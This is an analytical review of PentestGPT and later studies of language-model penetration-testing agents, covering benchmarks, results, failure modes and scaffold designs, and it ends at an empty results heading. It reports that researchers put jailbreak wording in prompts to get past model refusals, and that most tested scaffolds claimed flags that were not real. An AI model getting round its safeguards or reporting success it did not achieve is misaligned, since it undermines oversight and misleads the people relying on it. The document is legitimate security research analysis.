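# PentestGPT and the evidence on penetration testing with large language models

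## What chatbots could do in a penetration test in 2023

PentestGPT is a software framework for penetration testing with large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The name also refers to the benchmark that its makers built to measure how much of the work such models could do. Deng, Liu and colleagues posted their first results in *PentestGPT* (2023) in August of that year, and presented a revised version (2024) a year later at the USENIX Security Symposium, an academic conference on computer security. There was little to compare PentestGPT with at the time. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a review that Deng co-wrote, covers 81 papers on the subject, of which 2 date from 2023 and 37 from 2025.

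### Penetration testing

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as testing in which assessors mimic real attacks, often with the tools attackers use. According to NIST, assessors in most tests look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single one would.

Deng and colleagues divide the work into five phases:

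1. Reconnaissance: the tester gathers information about the target.
2. Scanning: the tester finds out which services the target exposes to the network, and in which versions.
3. Vulnerability assessment: the tester works out which of those services are likely to have exploitable flaws.
4. Exploitation: the tester uses a flaw to get in.
5. Post-exploitation: the tester sees how far the access reaches and writes the report. On a practice machine the usual goal is to "root" it, meaning to gain full administrator control.

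NIST divides the same work into four phases (planning, discovery, attack and reporting) and notes that many groupings are acceptable. In its scheme, testers return from attack to discovery because a successful break-in usually reveals more to examine.

Parts of penetration testing were automated long before language models. Vulnerability scanners compare a system with databases of known flaws, but they only check whether a flaw may exist, and NIST warns of their high false-positive rates. Confirming a flaw means exploiting it, which takes labour and expertise and can damage the system under test. Deng and colleagues give three reasons why nobody had automated the whole process: it demands a deep understanding of vulnerabilities, it involves many specialised tools, and it needs a plan. Testers first survey the whole target, then examine the most promising service in depth, and must judge when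 to return to the survey. Planning turned out to be the hardest of the three requirements for the chatbots of 2023.

### The benchmark

The test sets available before PentestGPT were narrow. OWASP Juice Shop, which Deng and colleagues describe as the most widely adopted benchmark for web flaws, does not include privilege escalation, in which a tester moves from an ordinary account to administrator rights. Existing sets also tended to record only whether the final break-in succeeded, so a model that stalled at the first scan would get the same zero as one that stalled a step before the end.

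The group took 13 target machines from Hack The Box and VulnHub, two platforms that offer deliberately vulnerable computers for practice. Seven were easy, four medium and two hard. Together they cover every category in the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of web security risks. The group then split each machine's step-by-step solution into sub-tasks. Each sub-task is either a step in NIST's testing guide, Special Publication 800-115, such as network discovery or password cracking, or the exploitation of one type of flaw from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses.

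This gave 182 sub-tasks in 26 categories, of which six cover reconnaissance, eleven exploitation, five privilege escalation and four general techniques such as reading source code. An easy machine has 11 sub-tasks on average, and a medium or hard one has 17 or 18. Three certified penetration testers attacked the machines independently and wrote their own walkthroughs, and the group adjusted the sub-task lists where a machine had more than one valid solution. In the 2023 version by Deng and colleagues, the three certified testers who settled the difficulty ratings included some of the paper's authors, so the checking was not entirely external.

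Deng and colleagues believed their benchmark was the first in the field to credit partial progress. Most benchmarks up to 2026 still scored tasks as pass or fail, according to He and colleagues, although a few awarded points for milestones. A drawback of partial credit is that it gives unequal steps the same weight, so finding the open services on a machine counts as much as devising the attack that gets in.

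Every machine in the benchmark has an exploitable flaw. Deng and colleagues reasoned that a tester already examines many harmless services along the way, and that the aim was to find real vulnerabilities. As a result, nobody measured false alarms. The 2023 figures therefore don't show how often a reported weakness is real, which a company that hires a tester needs to know.

### A human to carry out the instructions

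The group tested three models through their public chatbot services: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Google's Bard, which then ran on a model called LaMDA. None of them could operate a computer in this set-up, so a human expert described the target to the model, carried out each step it proposed, and typed the result back in. This continued until the expert had compromised the target or could make no further progress with the model.

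In a sample dialogue in the revised preprint by Deng and colleagues, the tester told GPT-4 that it was assisting in a certified experiment and gave it only the target machine's network address and operating system. GPT-4 proposed checking that the machine was reachable and scanning it for open services. Given the scan results, it recommended starting with the web server, saying that web servers tend to offer more openings.

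The experts held the Offensive Security Certified Professional qualification. They had to carry out the models' instructions unaltered, even when they saw a clear error, and report the results without comment. The models were told not to use end-to-end vulnerability scanners, which would have done much of the testing for them, but they could use narrower tools that check for one kind of flaw.

The rule against helping the model had two exceptions. The first was for indispensable tools that have only a graphical interface. The expert operated these from their own knowledge, described each action and response to the model in words, and repeated a step if the model's reply identified a problem with it. The second was for commands that failed because the tool had changed since the model's training. The expert corrected such a command if they judged that it would have worked in an earlier version.

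Both exceptions are reasonable, but they let some human skill into the results, and it is hard to say how much. Isozaki, Shrestha and colleagues modelled their own benchmark on this one in *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024). They objected that the extent of human involvement was not clearly defined and that it was unclear when the group declared a task failed. They also watched a recorded demonstration of the finished PentestGPT framework on a Hack The Box machine. The operator worked out unaided that a firewall was blocking a tool, and picked out the useful part of the output before passing it on. The demonstration was not a scored trial, but it shows how easily an expert can slip into helping. Isozaki and colleagues also complained that retired Hack The Box machines are behind a paywall, which makes the tests harder to repeat.

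Happe and Cito (2023), in *Getting pwn'd by AI*, removed the human relay for a narrower task. They connected GPT-3.5 directly to a deliberately vulnerable Linux machine on which it already had an ordinary user account. A short script repeatedly ran the command the model proposed and returned the output. The model routinely gained administrator control. The experiment covered one machine and only the last part of a penetration test, so it provides little evidence about the rest of the process, but it does show that the human in the PentestGPT protocol was partly a design choice.

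### Results

GPT-4 finished 5 of the 13 machines, Bard 2 and GPT-3.5 one. No model finished a hard machine.

| | Easy machines (7) | Medium machines (4) | Hard machines (2) | Sub-tasks, easy (77) | Sub-tasks, medium (71) | Sub-tasks, hard (34) | Sub-tasks, all (182) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 55 | 30 | 10 | 95 (52%) |
| Bard | 2 | 0 | 0 | 29 | 16 | 5 | 50 (27%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 13 | 5 | 42 (23%) |

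According to the 2023 version, the group ran each model five times on each machine, 195 trials in all, and restarted the machines after every trial. The table counts a machine or sub-task as done if at least one of the five attempts succeeded, so a user with a single attempt should have expected lower scores. With 13 machines, one lucky run can move the headline score by almost eight percentage points. GPT-4's lead over the other two is too large for that to explain, but Bard and GPT-3.5 are probably too close to rank.

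The published figures differ a little from the first ones. In August 2023 GPT-4 had 87 completed sub-tasks instead of 95, while the totals for Bard and GPT-3.5 were the same as later. The ranking did not change, but the revision suggests that deciding what counted as a completed sub-task involved some judgement. (Whether the models had met walkthroughs of these machines in their training data is a separate worry, which belongs with the evaluation of the framework.)

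On the hard machines, the models completed the initial reconnaissance but failed to exploit what they had found. Designers of these machines plant "rabbit holes", services that look vulnerable but are not, and the real way in tends to be unusual. One target, Falafel, has database flaws that the standard automated tool cannot exploit, so the attacker has to devise the attack by hand.

Results by category of sub-task follow a similar pattern. Each of the three models completed 9 of the 12 port-scanning sub-tasks, in which the tester finds out which services a machine exposes. Nearly every test begins this way, and port scanning accounts for more than a fifth of the sub-tasks GPT-3.5 completed. GPT-4 did better than the other two at later stages. It completed 7 of 11 sub-tasks that involved searching through files, while the others completed 1 each. It also completed 8 of 11 that involved constructing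 a shell, which lets a tester run commands on the target, compared with 4 for Bard and 3 for GPT-3.5.

All three models did poorly at code analysis. GPT-4 completed 5 of 18 tasks and the other two completed 4 each, although Deng and colleagues list reading source code among the models' strengths. The order of the steps may explain part of this discrepancy. Isozaki and colleagues report that Deng's group stopped evaluating a machine at the first failed task. If so, every later step was recorded as not completed, whether or not the model could have done it, and a tester usually has to find source code before analysing it. Order cannot fully explain the low scores, though, because the models also did poorly at web enumeration, the early work of mapping a website (8 of 18 for GPT-4, 4 of 18 for the others).

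### Why the attempts failed

Deng and colleagues went through the 195 trials by hand and sorted the causes of failure.

| Cause of failure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost session context | 25 | 18 | 31 | 74 |
| False commands | 23 | 12 | 20 | 55 |
| Deadlock | 19 | 10 | 16 | 45 |
| Misread scan output | 13 | 9 | 18 | 40 |
| Misread source code | 16 | 11 | 10 | 37 |
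| No working exploit | 11 | 15 | 8 | 34 |

The counts add up to 285, well above the number of trials, and some of the trials succeeded. Many failed trials must therefore have had more than one cause, so the counts cannot be read as shares of failed trials.

The first failure on the list is lost context. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window and measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). A single scanning tool can produce thousands of tokens of output. As a test went on, earlier results dropped out of the window, so the model lost facts it needed to connect. The size of GPT-4's window in these trials is unclear because the paper gives 32,000 tokens in its description of the set-up and 8,000 in its discussion of the failures.

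A bigger context window might not have been enough, because the models also concentrated on whatever had come up most recently. They pursued one service as far as they could before turning to another, whereas an experienced tester would have stepped back and weighed the alternatives. Together with the lost context, this could keep a run on a single service until it got stuck. On a VulnHub machine called Hackable II, GPT-4 discovered that a file-transfer service accepted uploads, but it never connected this with a web service that gave access to the same files. Getting in required using both, so the attack stayed incomplete. Deng and colleagues designed PentestGPT largely to address this weakness.

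Happe and Cito saw the same fixation in their automated set-up, where GPT-3.5 had a window of about 4,000 tokens. Results varied considerably between runs because the model focused too much on one aspect of the system. It also requested lists of programs that might have provided a way to gain administrator rights, but did not use the lists. They took this as a sign that either the model or their script lacked multi-step planning. They noted that human testers also pursue unproductive leads, but get better at avoiding them with experience.

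False commands were the second most frequent cause of failure. The models often chose the right tool but configured it wrongly, and sometimes invented tools or modules that do not exist. GPT-4 made fewer such errors than the others. It had the highest count for only one cause in the table, failure to produce a working exploit, perhaps because it more often got far enough to need one. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with the model in 2023, reports a similar weakness. Outside security experts hired by OpenAI found that GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code fitted into its context window, but performed poorly at building exploits for them. OpenAI named hallucination and the limited context window as the main obstacles to using the model in cyber operations.

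Deng and colleagues also counted the steps that the models proposed but the walkthroughs did not need. The most common was brute force, or guessing one password after another, which the models proposed 235 times, more than once per trial on average. They proposed exploiting published vulnerabilities 81 times, and two kinds of injection attack 51 and 37 times. The models recommended guessing the password for nearly every service that asked for one. In the sample dialogue, GPT-4 suggested it in its first reply to the scan results. Guessing is sometimes the right step, and the benchmark has a category for it, but it wastes time as a default. NIST notes that trying every possible password can take months even when the tester already has the stored password hashes. Deng and colleagues suspected that the models had learned the tactic from reports of corporate break-ins, in which password attacks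 are common. GPT-4, the strongest model, proposed needless brute force most often, 92 times, compared with 75 for GPT-3.5 and 68 for Bard.

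## How PentestGPT worked and how much it helped

Deng and colleagues built PentestGPT to fix three of the weaknesses they had seen in chatbots: losing context, fixating on the latest lead, and giving false commands. They modeled it on human testing teams, in which a lead tester keeps the overall plan and junior testers each carry out one task without needing to know the rest. PentestGPT uses separate conversations with a language model for these roles, so the details of each command don't crowd out the plan.

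PentestGPT recommended steps, but a person still had to carry them out. The framework is small, with 1,900 lines of Python and 740 lines of prompts. Software like this, which holds a model's plan, memory, prompts and tools, is called a scaffold.

### The three modules

The Reasoning Module has the lead tester's role. It keeps a written outline of the whole test, called the Pentesting Task Tree, and works in four steps:

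1. The model turns the user's goal into a first version of the tree, following prompts that contain a definition and examples.
2. After each result the model updates the tree. A check then confirms that only the leaf nodes, the entries with nothing beneath them, have changed. If anything else has changed, the model must redo the update.
3. The model lists the tasks that are still open.
4. The model judges which open task is most likely to lead to a break-in, and passes it on.

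The tree addresses lost context by keeping findings after the scans that produced them have left the context window. Listing every open task before choosing one is meant to prevent fixation. The leaf check is based on the idea that a single action should change only the status of a lowest-level task, so a model that rewrites much of the plan has probably made something up. A false finding entered in the right leaf would still pass the check. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the module can still make mistakes, and give this as a reason to keep a human involved.

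The Generation Module is meant to prevent false commands. It opens a fresh conversation for each task, so the model's input covers only that task. The model first expands the task into detailed steps that suit the available tools, then writes the exact commands or describes what to click. This is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

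The Parsing Module shortens the text passed to the other two modules. It has separate prompts for four kinds of text (the user's intentions, tool output, web pages and source code), and the user must specify which kind they are supplying. The group considered storing old output in a searchable database instead, but many results were so similar that the search mixed them up.

Users can also question the Reasoning Module about its plan. The framework copies the tree into a separate conversation for these questions and changes the original only if the user explicitly requests it. This feature is sensible in a working tool, but in an experiment it gives the operator another way to contribute expertise. Deng and colleagues do not state whether their testers used it in the scored trials.

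### The task tree and a worked example

Formally, a Pentesting Task Tree is a pair *T* = (*N*, *A*). *N* is a set of nodes, each with a unique identifier. Every node has exactly one parent except the root, which has none, and any node can have children. *A* is a function that assigns to each node *n* a set of attributes *A*(*n*), which can differ from node to node. Each attribute is a pair (*a*, *v*) of a name and a value. For example, a node for a network scan could have the attribute (status, completed) and another that lists the services found.

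The idea comes from the attack tree, a diagram that security specialists use to map the possible routes to an attacker's goal. The model receives the tree as a nested plain-text list with labels such as "completed", "failed" and "to-do". Because each node has only one parent, a finding about one service sits in that service's branch even if it matters to another. The tree includes the findings from both branches, but the model still has to connect them.

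Getting into Hackable II, the VulnHub machine on which plain GPT-4 explored only the file-transfer service, required connecting findings from two services. According to Deng and colleagues, PentestGPT looked at both the file service and the web service before examining either in depth. It then found that the file service accepted uploads and that the web service gave access to the same files. On its advice, the tester used the two services together and got in.

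The complete tree for this machine has 19 numbered operations, from the first scan to full administrator control. Seven of them produced nothing useful, according to the diagram's labels. The tree also shows PentestGPT making a similar connection later, when it combined a user name it had noticed on the system with a password recovered from a file to gain access to a second account. Deng and colleagues highlight this connection in the revised preprint.

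PentestGPT still prioritized some steps poorly. The sixth operation was guessing passwords for the remote-login service, which came before any examination of the file service and failed. The group found that PentestGPT always tried this on machines with such a service, and that it put password guessing before vulnerability scanning. The designers also chose Hackable II as the example, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it worked.

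### Results on the benchmark

With GPT-4, PentestGPT completed 6 of the 7 easy machines, 2 of the 4 medium ones, and neither of the hard ones. GPT-4 alone completed three fewer in total.

| | Easy machines (7) | Medium machines (4) | Hard machines (2) | Sub-tasks (182) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 42 |
| PentestGPT with GPT-3.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4 alone | 4 | 1 | 0 | 87 or 95 |
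| PentestGPT with GPT-4 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 138 |

Deng and colleagues report a 228.6% improvement in their abstract, but this compares PentestGPT running on GPT-4, which completed 138 sub-tasks, with plain GPT-3.5, which completed 42. The figure therefore combines the benefit of the scaffold with that of a much better model. In their introduction, they report a gain of 58.6% when PentestGPT running on GPT-4 is compared with plain GPT-4. With GPT-3.5 on both sides, the gain is only 19%.

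Even the 58.6% is doubtful, because it is based on plain GPT-4's total of 87 in Deng and colleagues' 2023 version. The USENIX version revises that total to 95 in its table of chatbot results but still shows 87 in the bar chart comparing the chatbots with PentestGPT. The group seems not to have updated the chart or the percentages. Measured against 95, the gain is about 45%. That figure could be slightly unfair to PentestGPT, because whatever change in scoring raised GPT-4's total might have raised PentestGPT's too.

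PentestGPT helped GPT-4 far more than GPT-3.5. With it, GPT-4 completed at least 43 more sub-tasks and GPT-3.5 completed 8 more. Deng and colleagues attribute GPT-3.5's results to a lack of knowledge about penetration testing. A model without that knowledge presumably gains little from a good plan because it can't carry out the steps.

Most of GPT-4's improvement came on the medium machines, where completed sub-tasks rose from 30 to 57 (using the revised table). They rose from 55 to 69 on easy machines and from 10 to 12 on hard ones. Medium machines have longer solutions than easy ones, so better record-keeping probably matters more there. Hard machines have solutions about as long as medium ones, but they often require modifying existing tools, and the group acknowledges that its design gave the models no new knowledge of vulnerabilities.

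The remaining failures also had little to do with memory. PentestGPT could not interpret images. It struggled to write working attack code within a limited number of tries, especially at the level of machine instructions. In one case it collected people's names from a website but did not use them to build a list of likely passwords, as a human tester might.

The group studied how chatbots failed on these 13 machines, built PentestGPT to correct those failures, and then tested it on the same 13, so some of the gain may be specific to them. The group had also promised a comparison with human experts, but the results contain no scores for human testers.

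Some models also refused to produce hacking material. Deng and colleagues included jailbreak techniques in their prompts, which are wordings designed to get past a model's safeguards. The scores therefore describe models with some of their restrictions bypassed, and changing those restrictions could change the scores even if the models' skill stayed the same.

### Removing one module at a time

The group ran an ablation study, disabling one component of PentestGPT at a time to see which ones mattered. All versions used GPT-4.

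| | Machines (13) | Sub-tasks (182) |
|---|---|---|
| Full PentestGPT | 8 | 138 |
| Without Parsing | 6 | 115 |
| Without Generation | 5 | 100 |
| Without Reasoning | 4 | 74 |
| GPT-4 alone | 5 | 87 or 95 |

Without the Reasoning Module, the system completed only 53.6% as many sub-tasks as the full version, and fewer than plain GPT-4. The loss of the task tree accounts for only part of the difference. Deng and colleagues explain that the Generation Module kept producing detailed steps, which cluttered the conversation, and that its prompts did not suit a system without a plan.

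The version without Generation, which kept the tree and the Parsing Module, better shows what the tree achieved with little support. It beat plain GPT-4 by only 5 to 13 sub-tasks, while the version with the tree and Generation but no Parsing beat it by 20 to 28. So most of the benefit appears to come from combining a plan with a separate process for carrying it out. Nobody tested any of the modules alone. The group also doesn't report how much results varied between runs, so the smaller differences could be noise.

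Removing the Parsing module reduced performance the least. Deng and colleagues call the drop slight, although PentestGPT completed 23 fewer sub-tasks and two fewer machines without the module. They say the drop was small because GPT-4's 32,000-token window was generally large enough for the output. Elsewhere they argue that the same window might be too small for a penetration test. Both can be true if the window could hold individual results but not a whole test. In that case, the tree would serve as memory and Parsing would mainly save space. Larger windows would then make Parsing redundant before the other modules.

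### Live machines and a hacking contest

The group also tried PentestGPT on targets outside the benchmark. Ten were active machines on Hack The Box, five easy and five medium, which users around the world were attacking at the time. The others were the 21 challenges of picoMini, a capture-the-flag contest, in which teams prove they have solved a challenge by finding a hidden text string. PentestGPT ran on GPT-4, and a target again counted as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeded.

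| | Solved at least once | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Live machines, easy | 4 of 5 | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| Live machines, medium | 1 of 5 | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| picoMini challenges | 9 of 21 | 26 of 105 (25%) |

The right-hand column shows how often a single try succeeded, based on totals from the published tables. Deng and colleagues defend the one-in-five rule by arguing that real testers and contestants can also try repeatedly. PentestGPT solved two of the nine picoMini challenges only once in five attempts, and it solved no challenge worth more than 250 points.

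The number of live machines solved varies within the paper. The individual results and accompanying text show five, but the introduction gives four and the total row six. In the 2023 version, Deng and colleagues reported three easy and five medium machines, for a total of eight. Five is the most credible number because the attempts behind it (17 successes in 50) add up.

The trial on live machines cost $131.50 in model fees. The group reports an average of $21.90 per target, which is the total divided by six. With five machines solved, the cost per solved machine was $26.30. These figures exclude the time of the person who carried out the instructions, which would probably have cost much more.

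Agile, the only medium machine that PentestGPT solved, may have been one of the easier ones. About 4,400 users had completed it, compared with 1,200 to 2,300 for each of the other four. But Agile may just have been available for longer.

The picoMini score has similar discrepancies. The introduction gives it as 1,500 out of a possible 4,200, but the solved challenges add up to 1,400 points, and the point values listed for all 21 challenges add up to 5,600. Deng and colleagues report that the score put PentestGPT 24th among 248 teams.

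That rank compares PentestGPT's later attempt with the scoreboard of the original contest. According to picoCTF's announcement, *picoMini by redpwn* (2021), the contest ran from 7 to 10 May 2021, and only teams from US middle and high schools could win prizes. One participating team, ret2basic, reports in its own *picoMini by redpwn* that it finished 28th out of 248 that year, which confirms that PentestGPT was ranked against this contest's field. PentestGPT tackled the challenges about two years later, without the four-day deadline and after solutions had appeared online, so the rank gives only a rough idea of how good its score was.

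### Whether the models had seen the solutions

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a test's solutions. Practice machines are especially prone to this because enthusiasts publish walkthroughs. A model may then recall how to break in instead of working it out, and its success would be weak evidence that it could attack an unfamiliar system.

Deng and colleagues took two precautions. They asked the models whether they knew each machine, and they say the benchmark consists of machines launched after 2021, too recent to be in OpenAI's training data. In the 2023 version of their paper, they said only that the benchmark included such machines.

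Asking a model what it knows is weak protection, because a model can reproduce material from its training without being able to identify its source, and chatbots of this period often gave false answers confidently. The release dates are easier to check. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives September 2021 as the cutoff for the vast majority of GPT-4's pre-training data, with a small amount of later material.

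| Target | Released | Earliest walkthrough identified here | Position relative to September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | September 2018 | March 2019 | Both before |
| picoMini | May 2021 | May 2021 | Both before |
| Hackable II | June 2021 | October 2021 | Release before, walkthrough just after |
| Agile | March 2023 | – | After |
| Sau | July 2023 | – | After |

The group used Carrier, a Hack The Box machine, to demonstrate how the task tree changes during a test. The paper's reference for Carrier dates from September 2018, and a detailed walkthrough, *HTB* (0xdf, 2019), gives the machine's release date as 22 September 2018. The walkthrough appeared on 16 March 2019, the day the machine was retired, so GPT-4 could easily have encountered it in training.

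Hackable II, which is part of the benchmark, is not from after 2021 either. A listing on Vagrant, a site for sharing virtual machines, repeats VulnHub's release date of 15 June 2021. *HACKABLE*, a walkthrough by LetsPen Test (2021), followed on 14 October, just after the main cut-off. Contamination is possible but less likely here, and plain GPT-4's failure to connect the two services suggests it had not memorised the solution.

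For picoMini, solutions were public months before the cut-off. *Writeups for picoMini by redpwn* (Hsu, 2021), published one day after the contest ended, explains two of the nine challenges that PentestGPT solved. *picoMini by redpwn 2021* (Mao, 2021), published in June, gives solutions to challenges that Mao wrote or helped to write. Mao noted that other people's solutions were already online. However, PentestGPT failed all five attempts at scrambled-bytes, even though Mao's page covers it. By Hsu's account, the two challenges she explained were the easiest in the contest, so PentestGPT might have solved them without a published solution.

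Contamination would probably distort the absolute scores more than the comparison between PentestGPT and plain GPT-4, because both used the same model and so would have had the same memorized solutions. The effect would not cancel out completely, though, because a scaffold that breaks a test into familiar steps might make it easier for the model to retrieve a memorized solution.

The live machines are better evidence of what the system could do on unfamiliar targets. Hack The Box's page *Agile* (2023) gives that machine's release date as 4 March 2023. Sau, which PentestGPT solved in all five attempts, came out on 8 July 2023, according to Califano (2026) in *HackTheBox*. Both dates are well over a year after the main cut-off. Walkthroughs were also unlikely to be available during the trials, because the platform permits them once a machine is retired, according to a user in Hack The Box's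 forum thread *Official Broker Discussion*.

Even so, ten machines are a small sample, and a human expert still carried out the steps. The cleanest trial of 2023 supports the claim that PentestGPT could break into some new, mostly easy targets. But the group did not run plain GPT-4 on the live machines, so the evidence that the scaffold improved results still comes from the 13 older benchmark machines.

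## From adviser to autonomous agent, 2024 to early 2026

Most systems that followed PentestGPT were agents, in which a language model runs commands and reads the results without a human operator. The models also improved greatly over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from the scaffolds. Several groups have tried to find out by changing the scaffold while keeping the model the same, or the reverse.

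### Independent re-tests

In 2024 Isozaki and colleagues re-ran PentestGPT with two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on 13 VulnHub machines with 152 sub-tasks. They set stricter limits on what the human operator could do and allowed five tries on most steps. When PentestGPT failed a step, the testers supplied the answer and moved on. Their figures add up to 52 completed sub-tasks for GPT-4o (34%) and 65 for Llama (43%). Neither model got full control of a machine without failing a step.

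PentestGPT's designers had reported 138 of 182 sub-tasks (76%) completed with the older GPT-4. The different machines and the counting of one trial instead of the best of five probably explain some of the gap. But newer models and help after each failure should both have raised the later scores, so the operators in the original trials may have contributed more than the designers intended.

Henke (2025), in *AutoPentest*, compared an autonomous scaffold with an ordinary chatbot running the same model. AutoPentest gave GPT-4o a planner, specialised workers, web search and a library of reference documents, while a person only approved its commands. With ChatGPT, a person copied out the commands and pasted back the results. In June 2024 each approach had two hours on each of three easy Hack The Box machines, all newer than GPT-4o's training data. AutoPentest saved labour but performed hardly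 any better, completing 13 of 63 sub-tasks in its best runs, while ChatGPT completed 12. AutoPentest cost $96.20 in model fees, against $20 for a month of ChatGPT.

A much larger comparison, *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), followed in April 2026. It covered 13 open-source scaffolds, all running on DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2. Each attempted 22 web tasks twice. Harder tasks earned more points, and the maximum score was 130. The researchers also tested two general-purpose coding agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, with only short prompts. The best specialised scaffold scored 88. The coding agents scored 72 and 69, ahead of nine of the 13 specialised systems. An autonomous version of PentestGPT came last with 18, but an outside project had modified it, so the score is weak evidence of how the designers' own versions would perform.

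This result suggests that features built specially for penetration testing often add little. It doesn't mean that a bare model is enough, because coding agents are themselves mature scaffolds. Knowledge bases sometimes did harm. Of six scaffolds that used one, three scored markedly higher once Peng and colleagues removed it, mainly because the retrieved material did not match the target. Another scaffold let the model keep notes, which it wrote often but reread in only two of the logs. Eight of the 13 scaffolds reported at least one flag that was not real.

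### Five scaffolds on newer models

PentestGPT's lead designer returned to the question in February 2026. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, tested five scaffolds on three sets of targets:

- XBOW has 104 web security tasks, most of which take one to three steps.
- The original PentestGPT benchmark has 13 machines.
- GOAD (Game of Active Directory) is a cyber range, a simulated network of several machines. Its five Windows hosts use Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts across an organisation, and a successful attack takes five to ten linked steps.

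The table gives the best of three trials with GPT-4o and with GPT-5.

| | XBOW, GPT-4o | XBOW, GPT-5 | Machines (13), GPT-4o | Machines (13), GPT-5 | GOAD hosts (5), GPT-4o | GOAD hosts (5), GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 27% | 42% | 5 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| AutoPT | 28% | 40% | 4 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| PentestAgent | 34% | 49% | 6 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| VulnBot | 39% | 45% | 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Cochise | 34% | 43% | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

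On XBOW, the weakest scaffold with GPT-5 beat the strongest scaffold with GPT-4o, so choosing the newer model mattered more than choosing among these five designs.

Deng and colleagues go further and argue that the gaps between scaffolds shrink by over half as models improve, because most scaffolds make up for weaknesses that better models don't have. PentestGPT's summarising module, for example, dealt with small context windows. The explanation is plausible, but the results support it less well. On XBOW the range narrowed only from 12 percentage points to 9, and the drop comes close to half only when measured relative to the lowest score. On the 13 machines, they report that the spread fell from two machines to one, but this leaves out Cochise, a specialist in Active Directory. With Cochise included, the spread grew to four.

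The group also doesn't say who or what carried out the original PentestGPT's instructions in these trials. If the setup differed from the one used in 2023, that could have changed the tool's scores.

### Type A and Type B failures

To see why the agents failed, the group took 200 records of unsuccessful attempts, 40 from each scaffold. Two researchers classified them independently and then settled their disagreements.

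They recorded a Type A failure, or capability gap, when the agent had the right idea but couldn't carry it out. It might correctly propose a database attack but then use the tool wrongly. Such failures made up 42% of the total. As a check, they gave PentestGPT the missing tool documentation, and its XBOW score with GPT-4o rose from 27% to 38%.

They recorded a Type B failure, or complexity barrier, when the agent had already used its tools successfully in the same session but still lost its way. These made up the other 58%:

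| Type B failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Forgetting earlier findings, such as a password | 18% |
| Committing too early to one line of attack | 16% |
| Poor balance between exploring and attacking, such as endless reconnaissance | 12% |
| Completing single stages but failing to link them | 12% |

The first two are familiar from the chatbots of 2023.

The balance between the types depends heavily on the targets. On XBOW's short tasks, 68% of failures were Type A, while on GOAD 79% were Type B. The overall split therefore reflects how many records came from each benchmark.

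According to Deng and colleagues, the shared cause of Type B failures is that agents can't judge how hard a task is while working on it. An agent that doesn't know whether a path needs 3 more steps or 30 has no good reason to leave it. They say adding difficulty estimates cut the Type B rate from 58% to 27% and left the Type A rate unchanged, but they give no details of that test.

### The difficulty index

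PentestGPT version 2 is a single agent with three main additions. A tool layer gives the model fixed instructions for 38 security tools and checks its inputs before a tool runs. A memory store keeps hosts, passwords and other findings outside the conversation. A planner keeps a tree of possible attacks and scores the difficulty of each branch. Ordinary software maintains this tree, whereas in the original PentestGPT the tree was text that the model rewrote.

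The score is called the Task Difficulty Index (TDI). It runs from 0 to 1, and higher means harder:

TDI = 0.3*H* + 0.3(1 − *E*) + 0.2*C* + 0.2(1 − *S*)

- *H*, the horizon, is the model's estimate of how many steps remain. The software rescales it so that the open branch with the fewest steps gets 0 and the one with the most gets 1.
- *E*, the evidence, is the average confidence score of the findings along the branch. A working password scores 1.0, a confirmed flaw with a published exploit 0.8, a software version with known flaws 0.5, and a service about which little is known 0.3.
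- *C*, the context load, is the fraction of the context window in use.
- *S* is the success rate on the branch so far. Laplace smoothing, which in its standard form adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, keeps a few results from pushing it to 0 or 1. An untried branch then starts at 0.5, and three straight failures bring it down to 0.2.

*H* is rescaled because, in a pilot study of 50 records, the model's estimates were off by 4.2 steps on average but ranked the branches fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.71).

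The agent attacks when a branch scores below 0.3 and gathers more information when it scores above 0.6. Between those thresholds, the model uses the scores to choose which to do. The software drops a branch that still scores above 0.8 after three attempts, but finding a new password can restore it.

In an invented example, an agent has four findings on a branch, scored 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, so the average, *E*, is 0.475. The branch is of medium length (*H* = 0.5), the context window is 20% full, and the agent has not yet tried an attack (*S* = 0.5). The index is 0.15 + 0.1575 + 0.04 + 0.10, or about 0.45, so the model decides whether to attack. On a second branch, the goal looks at least as far away as on any other (*H* = 1), the evidence is weak (*E* = 0.3), the window is 70% full, and three attempts have failed (*S* = 0.2). The index is 0.30 + 0.21 + 0.14 + 0.16 = 0.81, so the software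 drops the branch.

No finding scores below 0.3, so a branch can pass the 0.8 threshold for being dropped only when the context window is more than 45% full, however often the agent has failed. Yet the memory system starts compressing material at 40%. Deng and colleagues report that version 2 dropped 4.2 branches per machine on average, so either the window often filled well past that point or the software doesn't follow the published formula exactly.

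The index also influences which branch the agent works on next. The planner picks the branch with the highest value of

promise + √2 × √(ln *N* / *n*) − 0.5 × TDI

where *N* is the number of actions so far and *n* the number spent on that branch. "Promise" is a running estimate, between 0 and 1, of the chance that the branch will lead to a break-in. The middle term favours branches that the agent has rarely tried, and the last one penalises difficult branches. On 30 records set aside for tuning, removing the penalty lowered the share of completed sub-tasks from 73.8% to 68.4%. Changing the weights inside the index made less difference, with scores between 70.8% and 73.8%.

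### Results and ablation

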